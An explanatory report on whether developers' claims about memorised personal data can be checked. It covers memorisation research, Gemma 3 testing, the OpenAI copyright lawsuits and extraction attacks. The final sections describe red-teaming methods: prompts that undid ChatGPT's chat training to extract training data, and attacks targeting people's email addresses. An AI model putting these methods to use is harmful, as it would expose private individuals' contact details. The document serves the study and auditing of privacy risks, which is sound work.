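# Can developers credibly verify claims about what personal data a model memorised?

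## What does it mean for a model to have memorised personal data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train one by running an enormous collection of text through it, most of it from the web. Much of that text concerns real people: a phone number on a club's page, a CV, a post about an illness. A model can retain some of this text closely enough that someone can extract it, which researchers call memorisation. Developers may tell customers and supervisory authorities (the public bodies that enforce data protection law) that they left certain data out of training, that their model does not reveal personal data, or that it contains none. Checking any of these claims requires a clear account of what memorisation is and how it differs from the other ways a chatbot can print a person's details.

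### How a record ends up in the weights

Software first cuts every training document into tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model is a list of numbers, often many billions, called weights or parameters. Given a run of tokens, the weights determine a probability for every token that might follow. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Engineers call the size of the error the loss, and training repeats this step many times to reduce it.

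This procedure does not distinguish between general knowledge and particulars. A model can predict the word after "The capital of France is" using a fact that helps with thousands of other passages. No general rule yields the digits of a phone number, so the loss on a passage containing one falls only if the weights come to hold something specific to that passage. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which the training data contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If someone later types "My phone number is" and the model's most likely continuation is "555-6789", the number is extractable. The digits exist as small adjustments spread over many weights, so nobody could find them by opening the weights file. They appear only when the right words come before them.

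A model has memorised a particular training record if it retains the record in a way that lets someone recover all or part of it. Formal definitions add conditions on the prompt and on how closely the output must match the record.

### One phone number, four explanations

Suppose a woman named Marta Keller repairs violins in a small town. A user asks a chatbot for her phone number, and it gives the correct nine digits.

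The number may have come from the weights. A local orchestra listed it on a web page, other sites copied the page, the copies went into the training data, and the model memorised the number, meaning that training stored it in the weights along with her name.

The model may instead have inferred the number from the prompt. If Marta rents a room in a workshop whose lines all share their first seven digits, and the user's question includes the workshop's fax number, the model has only two digits left to fill in. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that this kind of inference accounts for much of what earlier researchers had counted as leaks. They tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' training data, in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 118 phone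 numbers, or 0.23% of those tried. The overlap between the prompt and the number averaged 85% when the model succeeded and 18% when it failed. Often the prompt already contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by only a digit or two. With only the less revealing prompts, recovery fell to almost nothing. These results are good reason to distrust raw counts of leaked numbers, but they don't show that the weights held none of them. A number can be both guessable from the prompt and stored in the weights, and a test that excludes guessable numbers would miss it.

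The chatbot may instead have read the number in its input. Many chatbots can search the web, and some keep notes from past conversations and add them to later prompts, so Marta's number might come from a page the chatbot has just opened or from something the user typed last spring. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes an apparent case. ChatGPT gave the reporter a real phone number, some years out of date, apparently from a PDF of a public-records request he had made in 2016. Copying a number from the input is a different ability from recalling it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, separated the two by training models on invented secret codes. Some models could repeat a code when it was in the input but couldn't produce it otherwise, even after many repetitions in training.

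The remaining explanation is luck. If all nine digits were random, a guess would match Marta's number once in a billion tries, so luck is a poor explanation when the user asked for her number by name. It is much more plausible when the user asked for a shop's number and got a stranger's, because in a country where half of all possible numbers are in use, about half of all invented numbers belong to somebody.

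The model holds a training record only in the first of these cases. Taking down the page should stop a chatbot from repeating a phone number it found by searching, but a number stored in the weights may still come out. A developer's claim that a model memorised no phone numbers also doesn't cover what its search tool will find.

The user, however, sees the same nine digits in each case and may not be able to tell where they came from. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish engineer, Fernando, who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. Where he could trace the source, it was mostly Google's Gemini Flash, and once ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) sets out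 the competing explanations. The AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thought it possible that the number had once appeared on commercial pages that went into the training data; Fernando has had the line only since 2021. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies AI at Cambridge and Valencia, suggested that the models might have generated the number without such a source, since they do not produce digits evenly and some combinations recur. Google also pointed to a possible hallucination, meaning output that a model makes up. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which is some evidence against the search tool as the source but settles little. The number's recurrence does not settle the question either, because a model could repeatedly produce a number it had memorised or one it tends to make up. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records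 a similar incident, in which a user asked for a train company's contact details and received a private person's number.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, and that a model can add two numbers correctly without ever having seen the sum. An output is therefore evidence of memorisation only when compared with what a similar model would do if its training data had not contained the record. Researchers call this similar model a reference model.

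### What makes memorisation more likely

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested how much of their training data the GPT-Neo models had memorised. These openly available models have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of text. The researchers prompted them with the beginnings of passages from The Pile and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. As a baseline, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a family of models trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases that any model could predict. The GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so these figures do not describe The Pile as a whole. The researchers estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the full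 collection.

The rate rose with model size, repetition in the training data and prompt length. Each tenfold increase in model size raised it by 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but often reproduced heavily duplicated ones. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens of the original text, and 65% when prompted with 450. Its weights were the same in both runs, so the shorter prompt failed to bring out much of what the model had memorised. For Marta, this means that a number on one obscure page was probably safe in models of that generation, while forty copies of the page put it at greater risk. A tester who types only her name may also miss a number that the orchestra's full page would have drawn out.

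These regularities do not always hold from one model family to another. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, whose makers had removed duplicates from partly different data. Its 66-billion-parameter model memorised a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. The researchers could not tell whether careful data preparation or the change of data was responsible. Size alone is thus a weak guide to what a current commercial model has memorised, especially when its training data is secret. In a separate set of models, removing duplicates cut memorisation from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times, but it did not help with those repeated more than about a hundred times, probably because it missed near-copies.

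Later experiments show that memorisation depends on more than the number of repetitions. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to a passage before it could recite much of the continuation, and that larger models needed fewer. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI studied fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. In one of their experiments, secret codes that appeared only twice left a clear trace when other codes appeared more often, but no detectable trace when every code appeared twice. Codes shown very late in training could also leave a stronger trace than codes shown far more often but earlier. Carlini and colleagues observed that comparatively small models rarely memorise what they saw once or twice, but these results mean we cannot assume the same of a model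 fine-tuned on, say, a company's customer emails.

### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues used compression to measure how much a model's weights can hold. They defined what a model has memorised about a record as the number of bits it saves in encoding that record, beyond what general knowledge of such text would save. To find the maximum, they trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so any bits saved must come from memorisation. As they added data, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

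Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the size of that text, so it cannot have memorised most of its training data. But nine random digits take only about 30 bits, so the same space could hold over 900 million phone numbers, if it held nothing else and no names to go with them. The limit therefore doesn't protect any particular person. This calculation also extrapolates the 3.6-bit figure well beyond the models it was measured on, the largest of which had about 20 million parameters.

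Estimates of a model's capacity differ by a factor of about five, depending on the data, the length of training and the way of counting. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in earlier work at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower value coming from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to a different set of models and found about 0.8. For LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers often use for fine-tuning, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2 bits per parameter in one model. Its method does not count sequences that the adapter has learned only in part, and it gave a reading of zero for some of the larger datasets although training had plainly changed the adapter.

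What a model memorises matters more here than exactly how much it can memorise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough real text, with duplicates removed, the models completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so on average their successes came from good prediction. The exceptions were passages full of rare words. One small model, trained on English text, could recite a stray Japanese sentence from a single token. An unusual surname followed by a string of digits is also rare text, so a reassuring average is weak evidence about the people most exposed.

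### Personal data is wider than phone numbers

A personal identifier is a string that points to one person, such as a phone number, an email address or an identity number. European data protection law defines personal data more broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a diagnosis, a salary or a quarrel with a neighbour, whether or not the person's name appears with it.

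A model can memorise a person's record even when the record contains no name or number. In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026) trained a small model on the hospital histories of 1,000 patients, each written as a sequence of clinical events, and deliberately trained it for far too long. Given enough of a patient's history, the model reproduced the next hundred events almost perfectly. It did much worse for patients outside the training data. Because illness follows patterns, the model might have predicted these events without memorising them, so the researchers attached a random label, A or B, to each history. The model recovered the labels of its training patients almost without fail but did no better than chance on 28,560 others, which clinical knowledge cannot explain. The experiment was designed to produce memorisation, so it does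 not estimate how often memorisation happens in ordinary training. A developer who searched this model's outputs for strings shaped like phone numbers would have found nothing.

A model can also disclose personal data that it never memorised. Fernando's number is information about him even if Gemini made it up, and in Petrini's view he could use his rights under European law to ask Google and OpenAI to remove it. A developer could therefore be right that its model memorised nothing but wrong that it discloses no personal data. When a model itself counts as anonymous is a separate legal question.

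### What a tester can see

How well a tester can tell these cases apart depends on their access to the model. A tester with black-box access can only send prompts and read the outputs. White-box access includes the weights, so the tester can also compute the probability the model assigns to any string.

That difference is large because a record can affect the model's probabilities long before the model will output it. Schwarzschild and colleagues used four-digit codes so they could rank the true code against all 10,000 possibilities, which can reveal slight traces of memorisation even when the generated text shows none. Using only the loss, Morris and colleagues could tell some models' training passages from unseen ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 out of 1, even though those models completed none of the passages. Some developers let outside users see a few token probabilities,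 which reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it.

Access to the training data is separate from access to the model, and often harder to get. Carlini and colleagues could prompt models with the original training text because The Pile was public, and they concluded that a proper audit of a large model probably requires such prompts. Someone who has the weights but not the data has to guess which records to look for.

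A tester with black-box access to a commercial chatbot is usually in the weakest position, because the answers come from a whole product that includes search, stored notes and rules about what to refuse. When Novak asked five chatbots for his number, four of them (Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini) declined. But when he gave Gemini one of his public numbers and asked whose it was, it named him correctly. A refusal is evidence about the rules the developer has added, but it doesn't show whether the model's weights contain the number.

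## What do developers claim, and what would prove each claim?

Developers' claims about personal data may concern the training data, the finished model, or its outputs. One claim can be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence. Most claims are one of five kinds: the developer did not use the data; it filtered out personal data; its tests found no personal data in the outputs; the model contains no personal data; or the developer has removed a particular person's data.

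Some of the most detailed recent examples come from lawsuits in New York, where news publishers and a group of authors are separately suing OpenAI over the text it used for training. These cases concern copyright rather than privacy, but the claims take the same form, and opposing experts have examined them more closely than anyone examines a typical model report.

### Five kinds of claim

In the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) admitted training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated books, but stated that no other model in the case learned from material "downloaded from Library Genesis". That claim is only about where the files came from, so it could be true of a model trained on the same books from another source. OpenAI acknowledged in the same brief that it trained the later models on text from other public websites, and that those sites contain some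 or all of the authors' books, at least in part. Blocklists have a similar weakness. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI argued in October that it had used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, but such a list could miss copies of their articles on other sites.

Someone has to search the whole training set for the content itself to settle whether a developer used certain data, and outsiders rarely can. In a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) describe inspecting its training data under tight controls in a single room in San Francisco. The court had agreed to this arrangement after OpenAI told it that the company had no tools to search the data efficiently. The publishers allege that OpenAI had already run such searches.

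Google says it filtered the training data for Gemma 3, a family of models that anyone can download, to "remove certain personal information and other sensitive data" (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The word "certain" leaves open which kinds, and the report does not estimate how much slipped through. A filter that catches 99% of 100 million phone numbers still leaves a million behind. An auditor could estimate the remainder by reading a random sample of the filtered text, which requires access to the training data but not to the model.

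The team also makes a claim about testing: "We observed no personal information in the outputs characterized as memorization." This reports the result of one procedure, and it could be true of a model that had memorised thousands of phone numbers if the procedure was poor at finding them.

A stronger claim is that a model contains no personal data, and developers word statements close to this one carefully. OpenAI told the court that a model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining", the main round of training. A few pages later, it acknowledged that models can encode specific sequences of text and may continue a memorised passage word for word. The Gemma Team added a footnote denying that a model holds a copy of its training data, while accepting that "in certain cases it is statistically able to generate such training data". Both were objecting to words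 like "store" and "contain" rather than discussing personal data in particular. For Marta Keller, the violin repairer, it is more useful to know whether anyone can get her number out of the model.

The remaining kind of claim would be that a developer had removed someone's data at their request. Suppose Google told Fernando, the Spanish engineer who kept getting calls meant for shops, that it had removed his number. That could mean Google had deleted the number from the data for future models, changed the current model's weights, or merely stopped the chatbot from printing it. OpenAI's description of its safeguards shows how the last of these can work. As the model writes, a filter checks the output against a list of sequences that internal tests had found the model likely to produce. A phone number on such a list would disappear from the chatbot's answers without any change to the weights.

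### How Google tested Gemma 3

The Gemma 3 test shows what a developer can do with full access to its own data. The team sampled a large amount of training text, spread evenly across the different collections. It gave the model 50 tokens from a sampled passage and compared the model's continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. The team called the passage exactly memorised if every token matched, and approximately memorised if the continuation was within an edit distance of 10%, meaning that few insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one text into the other. The memorisation rate is the share of all continuations that matched.

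Gemma 3 had much lower memorisation rates than Google's earlier models. Rates differed little between the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and were lower for the version with 1 billion. Approximate matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones, so a tester who counted only exact matches would have missed nearly everything Google classed as memorised.

The team then ran the memorised outputs through Google Cloud's Sensitive Data Protection service, which uses broad automated rules to flag text that may contain personal information. The service ignores context and raises many false alarms, because its designers preferred those to missed cases. It grades its findings as low, medium or high severity, and the team counted all three. The service flagged nothing in the memorised outputs of any Gemma 3 model. The team concluded that the rate of personal data in these outputs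 was low and below its detection thresholds, which is more cautious than saying there was none.

The test has two strengths. It prompted the model with real training text, which outsiders usually cannot do, and it used an oversensitive detector. But the developers ran the detector only on outputs that had already passed the matching step. Gemma 3's software splits numbers into single digits, so a nine-digit phone number takes up nine of the 50 tokens. If the model gave Marta's number correctly but reworded the rest of the passage, the continuation would fail the match and never reach the detector. The prompts were also short, and Carlini and colleagues had found that longer ones extract much more memorised text. Automated rules are also better suited to detecting email addresses than a medical history with no name attached.

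It would also help to know how many outputs the detector examined, since even a detector prone to false alarms may raise none if it examines only a few. The team describes its sample only as "a large portion" of the training data. With a memorisation rate of 0.01%, for example, a million prompts would yield 100 outputs to check.

Google has kept to much the same method. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, charts how often models memorised personal and sensitive data. Counting approximate matches raised that generation's memorisation total by only about half. *Gemma 2* (2024), the source of Gemma 3's matching procedure, reports memorisation rates below 0.1%, with somewhat more memorisation of code, wiki pages and scientific text than of other sources. A few months after Gemma 3, Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it had again observed no personal information in memorised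 outputs, this time from its Gemini 2 models. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *VaultGemma*, which presents a later Gemma model trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result.

### When a clean result means something

A tester can disprove a developer's claim that its model memorised no phone numbers by recovering one and ruling out luck, inference from the prompt and web search. Failed attempts don't prove the claim, because the next prompt might succeed. Nobody can try every prompt. Gemma 3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which allows some 10^271 prompts of 50 tokens.

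A test of a claim is credible if the model would probably have failed it had the claim been false. Suppose a model always passes when the claim is true, and an outsider is 50% confident in the claim before the test. If the test would expose a false claim 90% of the time, a pass should raise the outsider's confidence to about 91%. If it would expose a false claim only 5% of the time, a pass should raise it to only about 51%, however many prompts the developer ran.

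OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two studies by the company's expert in the publishers' case. In the first, he submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, collected more than 68,000 outputs and found no verbatim copying. In the second, he took 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets, and used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts, which are meant to force memorised text out. He recovered 2.3% of the articles' content on average. OpenAI cites both studies as evidence that copying is rare. But unless that 2.3% consists entirely of phrases any model could have guessed, the models had memorised some of the publishers' text and the first study failed to detect it. The first study's result is therefore not credible evidence that the models had memorised none of the text.

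A test that would expose a model that memorised 10,000 phone numbers may easily miss one that memorised only three. A developer should therefore say how much memorisation its test could have detected. If the sampling was sound, statisticians can calculate this from the number of attempts.

| Claim | Access needed | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not use the data | The full training set, with records showing that it is the right one | An independent search for the content, including copies from other sources |
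| It filtered personal data out | The training data after filtering | A random sample checked by hand, with an estimate of what remains |
| Its tests found none in the outputs | The model, training text for prompts, and full records of the test | A repeat by outsiders, who first show that the test finds records they know the model memorised |
| The model contains none | The weights and the training data | No test can prove this; the best support is a range of strong attacks that all fail, plus a mathematical limit on each record's influence |
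| The developer removed a person's data | The weights before and after, and the record itself | The same attacks on both versions, compared with a reference model |

### The 0.00012% dispute

Lawyers in these cases use "regurgitation" to mean the verbatim output of training text. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances, which OpenAI reports as a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest passage either side found was 43 words.

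The rate's denominator includes all conversations, even those about recipes, homework and computer code, in which nobody would expect a newspaper article to appear. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the publishers' expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample would contain anything relevant to their claims. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations, and 24 is 2% to 12% of them. The comparison is rough because the estimate came before the publishers had the sample, but it shows how much the rate depends on the denominator. In the authors' lawsuit, OpenAI's expert found 14 instances in 95 million outputs, which came from 20 million conversations. OpenAI calculated its figure of 0.00007% by dividing by the number of conversations. Dividing by the number of outputs would have given a rate about one-fifth as high.

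The definition of a match can matter even more. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, or about 0.7%, contained text that shared at least 16 words with the publishers' content. Under another threshold, Microsoft counted only 24 responses.

Even a very low rate of copying can produce many copied passages when a model is widely used. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company has over a billion users a week. If each had one conversation a week and the sample were representative, a rate of 0.00012% would mean about 1,200 conversations a week, or more than 60,000 a year, with passages copied from the articles in this lawsuit alone.

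Conversation logs also record what ordinary users received after OpenAI applied its refusal training and output filter, so they are good evidence about the product in normal use but weak evidence about what the weights hold. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In the authors' case, the longest match in the sampled conversations was 122 words, but the authors' expert, using more than 5.3 million prompts, got a model to produce 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. In the publishers' case, experts used more than 250 million prompts and some non-public models, and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles they were testing for. The New York Times alone is suing over about six million articles, according to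 the trade publication PPC Land, so a share close to 2.6% would mean more than 150,000 articles.

A rate from conversation logs is even less useful for personal data. Nobody in 20 million conversations may have asked for Marta's phone number, and then a search of the logs would find no leak of it even if the model had memorised it.

The publishers also say that the sample is unreliable. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit began, some in breach of a court order, and that it deleted or replaced 10% of the logs selected for the sample. They also say that OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, and that some of the remaining ones hide the plaintiffs' own names and web domains, which makes matches harder to find. OpenAI says it removed identifying details to protect its users. Replacing a tenth of the logs would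 not change the rate much unless the missing conversations contained unusually many matches. The publishers argue that the sample now under-represents conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, but copying in those conversations would come mainly from pages it had just opened rather than from memorisation.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on their main motions. The publishers are holding back their claims about OpenAI's outputs until the court decides whether to penalise the company over the logs.

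## What can extraction attacks prove, and what do they miss?

In an extraction attack, a tester uses prompts to try to make a model output text from its training data. Google's test of Gemma 3 and the two studies by OpenAI's expert in the publishers' case were extraction attacks. A successful attack is the most direct evidence of memorisation available, because anyone can compare the output with the original. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model did not memorise the text, because a better prompt might have succeeded.

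### The steps of an attack

A tester who has the training data can split a record in two and prompt the model with the first part, called the true prefix. A tester without the data has to invent prompts or find them elsewhere. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls a record discoverably memorised if the model completes it from its true prefix. It calls a record extractably memorised if an attacker without the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it. Developers usually report the test with true prefixes, known as discoverable extraction, as Google did for Gemma 3.

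Having the training data helps an attacker a lot, but it doesn't reveal everything the model memorised. Nasr and colleagues compared attacks with and without the training data on about 16,600 passages from The Pile, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. For the attack without training data, they prompted the model with short random snippets and collected several hundred billion tokens of output.

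| | True prefix succeeded | True prefix failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random snippets succeeded | 1,799 passages | 618 passages |
| Random snippets failed | 3,211 passages | 11,019 passages |

The true prefixes extracted 5,010 passages, about twice as many as the snippets did. But the snippets extracted 618 passages that the prefixes did not, so a developer who had the complete training data and prompted only with true prefixes would have missed 11% of the passages the model demonstrably memorised.

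The tester then has to check the output against the training data. For models with secret training data, Nasr and colleagues searched a nine-terabyte proxy built from four public text collections. They counted a match only when at least 50 tokens in a row agreed. To choose this length, they compared the collections with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe. A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of copying, but a phone number is far too short to produce one by itself.

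The last step is to rule out that the model produced the text without having memorised it. This matters a great deal for phone numbers and email addresses, but little for a page of prose.

### One query or thousands

The tester must also decide how to generate text from the model. A greedy query selects the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same output. Chatbots normally pick each token at random instead, favouring the probable ones, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

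Discoverable extraction usually relies on one greedy query per record. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can miss memorised text. In one example, the first 36 tokens of the true continuation were each the model's first choice, but the next was its second choice, so the greedy query took a different token and never returned to the original text. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the full continuation on each try, so a user would need about six tries on average.

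Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with two numbers. A record is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n separate samples from its true prefix would produce the rest of the record at least once with a probability of at least p. If one sample succeeds with probability q, then all n fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The condition is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, which is the same as:

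n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a tester gives a model the text that comes before Marta Keller's phone number on the orchestra's page, and each sample has a 0.001 probability of producing the number. For a 90% chance of seeing it, the tester needs log(0.1) / log(0.999), or about 2,300 samples. After 100 samples, the chance is still below 10%. A greedy query misses the number if even one digit is the model's second choice, and repeating the query produces the same wrong output.

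A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate q with a single query by multiplying the probabilities of the record's tokens. Without access to those probabilities, the tester has to estimate q by drawing thousands of samples of generated text.

Hayes and colleagues applied their measure to 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, an American energy company whose correspondence became public after its collapse. The Pythia models, another openly available family, trained on these emails as part of the Pile. Greedy queries extracted 1.3% of the passages from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and with enough samples the rate rose to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy test therefore missed more than four-fifths of what sampling could extract from each model.

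Greedy queries can also exaggerate what ordinary users are likely to see. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 87%, a greedy query returns the whole passage every time, but sampling returns it only about once in a thousand tries. Comparing models by greedy queries can also produce the wrong ranking. By the greedy test, the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters leaked more of the Enron emails than a GPT-Neo model of similar size. When Hayes and colleagues allowed for repeated sampling, GPT-Neo leaked more, whatever the number of samples. A developer's claim that its new model memorises less than the old one is therefore weaker if it rests on greedy queries alone.

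Someone still has to decide what probability counts as extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets a minimum q and counts every passage above it as extracted. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values, since a risk acceptable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal data. Someone who wants Marta's number can ring each number the model produces until she answers, so one correct number among many wrong ones may be enough to harm her.

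With a low threshold and enough samples, a model might produce almost any text by chance. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 spam emails that were not in the model's training data. At a threshold of 90%, with half a million samples per email, the test extracted 0.3% of the spam emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. Spam differs from office correspondence, so the comparison is imperfect, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by chance.

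### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) was the first large demonstration of an extraction attack. At the time, many researchers believed that large language models hardly copied their training data, because the models predicted unseen text almost as well as the text they had trained on. Carlini's team attacked the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, without access to its training data. They generated 600,000 pieces of text, some from an empty prompt and some from a few words of ordinary web text, and then looked for the pieces that GPT-2 was most likely to have memorised.

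For that search they mainly compared GPT-2's probabilities with a second measure of how predictable the text was, such as its size after ordinary file compression. If GPT-2 gave a high probability to a text that compression could barely shrink, the model had probably memorised it. Among texts generated from an empty prompt, 9 of the 100 candidates selected using GPT-2's probabilities alone were memorised, compared with 59 of the 100 selected using the comparison with file compression.

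The researchers picked 1,800 candidate outputs, searched the web for them, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorised. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in only one training document.

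A model can memorise a string from a single document if the document repeats it many times. In a separate test, Carlini and colleagues looked at web links that one document repeated between 8 and 359 times. The largest GPT-2 produced every link that occurred at least 33 times. A model could likewise memorise a member's phone number from a forum page that prints it under each of her posts.

The 604 texts amount to 0.1% of the output, but the researchers had checked only 1,800 pieces and called the figure "an extremely loose lower bound". Three years later, Nasr and colleagues attacked GPT-2 again, using automatic matching against their proxy, and recovered 165,628 different 50-token sequences from a billion tokens of output. The two counts use different units, since one long passage contains many overlapping 50-token sequences. Even so, the first attack had missed most of what the model had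 memorised.

Nasr and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found that their usual attack greatly understated how often it could be made to output training data. With that attack, only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to passages copied from the proxy, the lowest rate of any model they tested. A related model that continued text instead of chatting had a rate of 0.85%. The researchers suspected that chatbot training was hiding memorised text, and they found a way of prompting that made the model stop responding like a chatbot. It then output training data about 150 times as often as before.

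With $200 worth of queries, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They had changed only the prompts from the earlier attack. Anyone publishing the results of that earlier attack would have described the model as unusually private, but the researchers came to regard it as the least private they had studied.

The researchers examined 15,000 of these outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, email addresses and birth dates, and found that 16.9% contained personal information the model had memorised. When an output seemed to contain such details, they were real in 85.8% of cases. These percentages cover only outputs from the attack, so they don't measure how often the model revealed someone's details in ordinary conversations. The researchers counted a detail as real if it occurred in their nine-terabyte text proxy, where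 a few short strings could have matched by coincidence.

The 10,000 passages were only part of what the model had memorised. More than 93% of the memorised strings appeared just once in the output, which suggests that many more probably remain. A statistical estimate based on how often strings repeated put the total at 1.5 million or more 50-token sequences. That estimate may be far too low. The same method, applied to the first billion tokens of output from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, predicted at least 3.6 million memorised sequences, but the researchers eventually extracted over 30 million.

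The researchers then used the passages they had extracted to test discoverable extraction, the standard method. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had output, gave the model the true beginning of each, and asked for the last 50 tokens. It completed 3.5% of them exactly and another 4% almost exactly, so the method missed over 90% of passages that the same model had already produced. The sister model completed 75% of them. A developer who wants to know what its model has memorised should therefore test the version from before chat training, which outsiders usually can't obtain.

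Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the weakness in its model in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack worked only on that model. The later conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo chat training. It reports extracting thousands of training examples from commercial models, so blocking one attack evidently did not block them all.

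### Attacks aimed at personal identifiers

The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT collected whatever training data the models produced. For personal data, it is more useful to know how much of the identifying detail in a training set an attacker can recover, and whether the attacker can target a specific person.

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three attacks by what the attacker knows at the start. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training data and collects any names, addresses or other details that the model outputs. In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with a detail blanked out, such as "[blank] had chemotherapy in May", and tries to fill the gap. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right one.

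The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European Court of Human Rights cases, the Enron emails, and reviews of health-care providers. To extract details from a model trained on the court cases, they had it write about four million tokens from an empty prompt. The largest of the three models they compared revealed 23% of the identifying details in its training data, and the smallest revealed 9%. The largest model's rates were lower on the health-care reviews (14%) and the emails (7%).

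An attacker would also collect many false details. About 30% of the details generated by the largest court-case model appeared in its training data. The proportion was about half in the first 500,000 tokens and fell as the model generated more text. Models of different sizes also leaked largely different details, so a clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) tried to recover the email addresses of 308 specific people in the Enron data from GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model in the GPT-Neo family. With the true prefix, the best single query recovered 15.6% of the addresses, and 256 queries per person recovered 39.0%. With only the person's name, the corresponding figures were 2.6% and 14.0%. An outsider who knew only the names and queried once per person would therefore have found about eight of the 308 addresses, when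 at least 120 were recoverable. The paper also found that fine-tuned models leaked more than models that had gone through only their main training.

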